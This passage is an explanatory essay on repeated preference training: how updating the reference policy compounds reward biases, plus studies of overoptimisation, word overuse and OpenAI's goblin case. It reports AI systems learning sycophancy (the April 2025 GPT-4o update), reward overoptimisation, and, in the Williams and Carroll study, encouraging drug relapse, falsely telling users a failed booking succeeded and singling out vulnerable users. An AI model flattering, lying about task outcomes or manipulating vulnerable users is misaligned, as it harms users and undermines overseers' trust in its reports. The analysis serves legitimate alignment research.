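If the developer makes π₁ the new reference and keeps the same reward and β, the best policy in the second round is

π₂(y) ∝ π₁(y) × exp(r(y)/β) ∝ π₀(y) × exp(2r(y)/β)

Two exact rounds at a constant β produce the same policy as a single round at β/2. *Gibbs-Gap Policy Optimization for Off-Policy RL with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) proves that, in general, T such rounds produce the same policy as one round at β/T.

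Suppose 51% of raters prefer A to B, and the SFT model is equally likely to produce either. At β = 0.1, the policy produces A 60% of the time after one round, 69% after two, 88% after five and 98% after ten. No round changes the policy by a KL divergence of more than 0.02, so each looks like a minor adjustment, but after ten rounds the divergence from the SFT model is about 0.6.

If each round uses the previous round's model as its reference, the policy can keep moving toward answer A even when new votes are collected. If 51% of raters still prefer A, the refitted score gap is the same as before, because the reward model doesn't track how far the policy has already moved. Keeping the original reference model stops this drift because the target is then the same in every round. The starting weights don't affect that target, though they can affect the result when training stops early.

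If the reward changes between rounds, the tilts add up. With a new reference each time, the log-odds of A over B after several rounds are

starting log-odds + (sum of the score gaps from all rounds)/β

so an old error persists until a later round offsets it. In the quotation example, suppose the second round's raters turn out to be indifferent to quotations and the refitted bonus is zero. With the SFT model as the reference, quotations go back to 0.1% of responses. With the first round's policy as the reference, they stay at 52%. *TPMM-DPO* (2026) describes the same problem in repeated DPO, where noisy preferences bias one round's model and that model then becomes the next round's reference.

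Compounding the reward's effect over several rounds is useful when the reward is right. If the starting model solves a problem 10% of the time and a correct answer earns 1, the best policy at β = 1 solves it 23% of the time after one round, 45% after two and 94% after five. Later rounds also draw samples from a better policy. *Reference-Sampled Boltzmann Projection for KL-Regularized RLVR* (2026) points out that this helps most when the starting model produces good answers rarely but not never.

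### Repeated RLHF in a controlled test

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) credits Bai and colleagues at Anthropic with pioneering repeated RLHF in 2022. The Anthropic team's reward models had been unreliable among high-scoring responses, where the team had little data. The team collected new comparisons of such responses and restarted the policy from the SFT model in each round.

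Wolf and colleagues compared this design with the alternatives over four rounds. They used a 7-billion-parameter reward model in place of human raters and as the source of the "gold" score. The policy had 410 million parameters, and the proxy reward models had 70 million or 160 million. Each round added comparisons on 1,000 instructions. They ran most set-ups eight times.

Repeating the rounds improved the results. In the first round, the gold score fell below zero once the KL divergence passed about 200 nats. By the fourth, it stayed positive beyond that point for every way of combining the data. In one version, the researchers trained the reward model on only the latest comparisons and restarted from the SFT model, so the fourth round had the same amount of data and the same starting point as the first. It still did much better, because the ratings were of a later policy's responses.

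Keeping all the old comparisons worked better still, though by the fourth round that reward model had four times as much data. Averaging the reward models from different rounds, or their weights, brought no clear gain over using the latest one, although combining them became more useful with larger proxy reward models. For most methods, improvement slowed after three rounds, and some overoptimisation remained after four.

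Results depended heavily on where each round's policy started. Policies that restarted from the SFT model were the most reliable. Those that continued from the last policy overoptimised again in the second round and never recovered, with average gold scores at or below zero in rounds three and four. Starting between the last round's initial and final policies gave steady gains but didn't fix runs that had gone badly wrong. Because the KL penalty was measured from each round's starting point, these results don't separate the effect of keeping old weights from the effect of changing the KL reference.

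Theory does not guarantee that the cycle settles down, either. Wolf and colleagues call a reward model stable if optimising against it and then refitting it gives the same reward model. Known proofs of convergence require that a small change in the reward model causes only a small change in the policy's responses. RLHF often doesn't meet this condition. At β = 0.01, for example, if the score gap between two responses moves from +0.1 to −0.1, the probability of the first response falls from 99.995% to 0.005%.

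*Mutual-Taught for Co-adapting Policy and Reward Models* (2025) also updates the policy model and the reward model in turn. Some of its preference data pairs responses from before a policy update with responses from after it. Mixing these pairs with ordinary self-training pairs produced a better policy than using either kind alone. Both models were still improving in the second round.

### Selection amplifies, copying mostly doesn't

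A model that trains on its own output doesn't necessarily exaggerate its habits. In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) gave models traits such as superstitious optimism, mystical bliss and sycophancy, then trained each new generation on the previous one's responses. The traits mostly persisted or faded when each generation started from the original model and was trained with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The few increases were fragile. In one run, a model became more superstitious, but the increase didn't recur in any of ten repeats that used the same trained first generation and new random seeds.

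The results differed with DPO, where each round's preferred responses came from the latest model and the rejected ones from the original. The traits grew over a wide range of settings, in some runs to an extreme, when each round continued training the previous round's model and used it as the reference. When each round restarted from the original model, the traits grew only in the setting that combined a constant learning rate with a large dataset, and they stopped growing after the second round.

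The compounding formula predicts this pattern, although here too the starting weights and the reference changed together. The preferences were also artificial, since the newest model's response always won. Human raters might turn against a trait once it became extreme. If they didn't, a developer could miss the change, because an AI judge still rated most of the superstitious DPO models as coherent.

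The difference between copying and selecting is easy to calculate. Suppose a model gives answers A and B equally often. If its successor learns from a random sample of its answers, A stays at 50% on average. Now suppose people see two answers at a time and keep one, choosing A 60% of the time when the answers differ. If A's current share is p, its share among the kept answers is

p² + 2p(1 − p) × 0.6 = p + 0.2p(1 − p)

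A rises to 55% after one round, 74% after five and 89% after ten, even though the developer only ever imitates what people kept.

Mixing in data from outside the loop limits the drift. If a fifth of every training set comes from a fixed source in which A and B are equally common, A settles at about 68%. *Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation* (2025) proves more general results of this kind for raters who disagree and sometimes choose inconsistently. When people choose from a limited number of candidates, it guarantees a stable endpoint only if the share of outside data is large enough.

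### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI repeatedly updates the models in ChatGPT after release. By May 2025 it had made five major updates to the personality and helpfulness of GPT-4o, which it had launched a year earlier. One of these, completed on 25 April 2025, caused the model to flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive actions. OpenAI published two accounts of this update and its effects.

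The first, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, came out within days and attributed the problem to a focus on short-term feedback. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) followed on 2 May with more detail. OpenAI trains these models with reinforcement learning on several reward signals, including correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also brought in fresher data and changed how the model used memory.

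Before release, OpenAI's standard evaluations found no problem, and the small group of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but no release test measured sycophancy, and OpenAI released the model because users had responded well. By Sunday 27 April it had concluded that there was a problem with the model's behaviour. It changed the system prompt (the standing instructions the model receives) that night and on Monday began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

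OpenAI could observe these events directly, but it inferred their cause. Its "early assessment" was that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, may together have made the model more sycophantic. It believed that the changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the thumbs ratings had probably amplified the shift. It had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence of a broad effect. Neither account reports retraining the model without the thumbs signal, which would test the explanation directly.

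The explanation is plausible, because a small change in how the signals are weighted can reverse which response scores higher. Suppose the main signal scores a correction 0.3 higher than agreement, and users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings score agreement 0.5 higher. If the thumbs ratings have a weight of 0.5, correction scores 0.05 higher overall, but at a weight of 0.7, agreement does. For a model that starts evenly split between the two, raising the weight from 0.5 to 0.7 increases agreement from 38% to 62% at β = 0.1, and from under 1% to over 99% at β = 0.01.

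The trial with users was also a weak check for flattery. OpenAI judges such trials partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so a model that had learned to get a thumbs-up by flattering users would probably do well in them.

OpenAI said afterwards that it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and let concerns about behaviour block a launch even when user trials look good. It also planned to give long-term satisfaction more weight, offer an optional early test phase for some releases, and announce even small updates along with their known limitations.

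### Training on feedback from users who can be manipulated

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested what repeated training on user ratings could lead to. They used KTO, a method that learns from single responses marked good or bad, as with a thumbs up or thumbs down. In each round, Llama-3-8B-Instruct talked with simulated users, received their ratings and trained on them. The four settings were therapy-like conversations, travel bookings, advice about risky actions, and political questions. Llama-3-8B-Instruct also simulated the users' ratings, except in the risky-action setting, where GPT-4o-mini did.

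The model had already received safety training, but it learned harmful behaviour within a few rounds. It encouraged users who wanted to return to drugs to do so. When a booking tool failed, the model told users that the booking had succeeded. Larger Gemma 2 models, with up to 27 billion parameters, also became much more harmful.

The researchers then made most of the therapy users give sensible ratings. Even when only 2% rewarded harmful encouragement, the model learned to recognise them from their background descriptions and behaved properly with everyone else. Such a small minority is enough because the training objective is maximised separately for each prompt, and the prompt here includes information about the user. Ratings from the other 98% therefore don't count against a response that only the 2% receive. A smaller minority provides fewer examples to learn from, but the best policy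 for those users stays the same.

Paid raters are harder to exploit in this way because the model usually has no information about who will judge its answer. It can learn only what gets high ratings from raters in general.

The remedies helped only partly. Ordinary safety data did little to reduce the harm, even when it made up as much as 75% of the training set. Having GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations before training often helped, but in the booking task the model learned to talk users out of booking instead of lying about success. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed no change after training. The therapy model scored the same as the original model when 2% of users were vulnerable.

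Williams and colleagues chose what their simulated users would reward, so the experiment doesn't show how many real users reward harmful answers. They call their set-up for advice about risky actions unrealistic because its simulated users rated the chatbot higher after taking the harmful action. The experiment does show that if a recognisable minority of users rewards harmful answers, a model trained this way can learn to identify those users.

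### "Delve" and the search for its cause

Some effects of training are visible in published text. In *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, Juzek and Ward (2024) analysed 26.7 million abstracts from PubMed, a database of mostly biomedical research. They identified 21 words, including "delve" and "intricate", that ChatGPT-3.5 overused and that had become much more common in the abstracts between 2020 and 2024 for no obvious scientific reason.

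They then looked for the cause. The words were far rarer in Wikipedia, news text and scientific abstracts than in ChatGPT's writing, so ordinary training data probably wasn't responsible. One popular theory was that the raters spoke varieties of English in which "delve" is common, such as Nigerian English, but samples of different national varieties didn't support it. A comparison of two versions of Llama 2 pointed to the later stages of training. Human and ChatGPT abstracts were about equally predictable to the base model, but the ChatGPT ones were clearly more predictable to the chat model. An exploratory experiment with human raters was inconclusive, partly because participants seemed to have become wary of "delve".

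*Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (Juzek and Ward, 2025) tested the link to ratings more directly. The base version of Llama 3.2 and a version with instruction and preference training continued the same 9,853 abstracts. The trained version used "nuanced" 51.4 times per million words, compared with 0.6 for the base version. Juzek and Ward then generated pairs of abstracts on the same topic and of similar length, one with many of the words that had become more common and one with few. They recruited 400 people from the kinds of countries where AI companies often hire raters, mostly in Africa.

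After exclusions, 4,039 ratings remained, and 52.4% favoured the version with more of these words. Training could turn this slight preference into a strong tendency. A 52.4% vote corresponds to a score gap of 0.10. With that gap, a model that initially produced both versions equally often would produce the favoured one 72% of the time at β = 0.1 and more than 99.9% of the time at β = 0.01.

The evidence for the preference is weaker than it looks. The main significance test treats all 4,039 ratings as independent, although each person gave up to 20. A second analysis allows for differences between people and between abstracts, but it tests whether the preference rate differs from zero, when it should test whether it differs from 50%. Its figures imply a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, so 52.4% is only 1.5 standard errors above 50%. In the pairs where the word-heavy version contained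 "nuanced", the word whose use had increased most, only 46.6% of ratings favoured that version.

The two Llama versions also differ in more than preference training. Newer evidence makes SFT a serious alternative explanation for word overuse, although Juzek and Ward argue that it isn't known to cause it. *The One-Word Census* (2026) asked models 96 questions with one-word answers and compared their answers with those of 105 models. In OLMo 3.1 32B, the share of answers that matched the other models' most common answer rose from 23% to 54% during SFT, the largest increase at any stage of its training. Base models already favoured the most common answer, ranking it first among about six popular answers 56% to 68% of the time, compared with 17% by chance. These results suggest that pretraining creates the tendency and SFT strengthens it, though giving short answers isn't the same as choosing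 words in prose.

Preference training may still add to the effect. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) found that models' outputs have become more similar in meaning from one generation to the next. In the two training pipelines it traced, preference optimisation made outputs more similar in both meaning and vocabulary. Differences in layout and style did not change consistently.

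There is less evidence about sentence patterns than about single words. *Artificial Epanorthosis* (2026) examines the habit of stating something and then emphatically correcting it, and suggests that preference tuning is partly responsible. The paper acknowledges that it extrapolates this from the research on single words and doesn't compare models before and after tuning.

### How a habit passes from one release to the next

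A stranger case is better documented, because the developer could inspect its own training data. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the release of GPT-5.1 and rose further in later models. At the time, ChatGPT offered a "Nerdy" personality, which produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin". Its responses averaged about 78 times as many mentions as those from the rest of ChatGPT.

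OpenAI compared responses that mentioned such creatures with responses to the same training tasks that didn't. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy style gave higher scores to the responses with creatures in 76.2% of the datasets. This reward applied only when the model was instructed to be nerdy, but during training, mentions of the creatures increased by nearly the same proportion without those instructions.

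OpenAI also found many mentions of goblins in the supervised fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5. It describes a loop in which a reward makes a word more common in a model's responses, those responses become training examples, and the next model learns the word by imitating them. GPT-5.5 never had the Nerdy personality but mentioned the creatures more than GPT-5.4 did. OpenAI retired the personality, dropped the reward and filtered the data, but GPT-5.5 had begun training before OpenAI found the cause.

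OpenAI directly observed the bias in the reward and the goblins in the data. It is less certain how much of the rise in GPT-5.5 came from the reused examples, since OpenAI doesn't report training a version without them. OpenAI also doesn't say whether human ratings shaped the Nerdy reward, so the case explains how a habit can survive between releases better than it explains the overuse of "delve".

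### When the raters change too

Raters read AI-written text between rounds, which could change what they prefer. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (2026) models this as a loop in which a model's output shifts people's preferences and those preferences select its next training data. It cites experiments in which biased writing assistants shifted users' opinions, and others in which AI help changed the words people used in their writing and made their work more alike.

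The rise of "delve" in scientific abstracts is weak evidence of such a change, because scientists may have pasted in text from ChatGPT. Juzek and Ward add that almost all the overused words were becoming more common before language models arrived. Models may therefore have sped up an existing trend, particularly if raters are young and prefer newer usage.

Repeated exposure to the same wording could make raters like it more or less. If they come to like familiar wording, they will favour it more strongly in each round. The reactions to "delve" and "nuanced" suggest that people can also tire of a word once they associate it with AI. Neither experiment followed the same raters over several releases, so the results can't show which effect is stronger.

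How quickly a model would respond to such a change depends on the reference policy. Suppose 52.4% of raters favour a word for five rounds, and then a backlash reduces this to 47.6%. If the reference has stayed at the original SFT model, the next round's target uses the word less than half the time. If the reference has been updated each round, the new votes cancel only one of the five earlier shifts towards the word, and at β = 0.1 the target still uses it 98% of the time.
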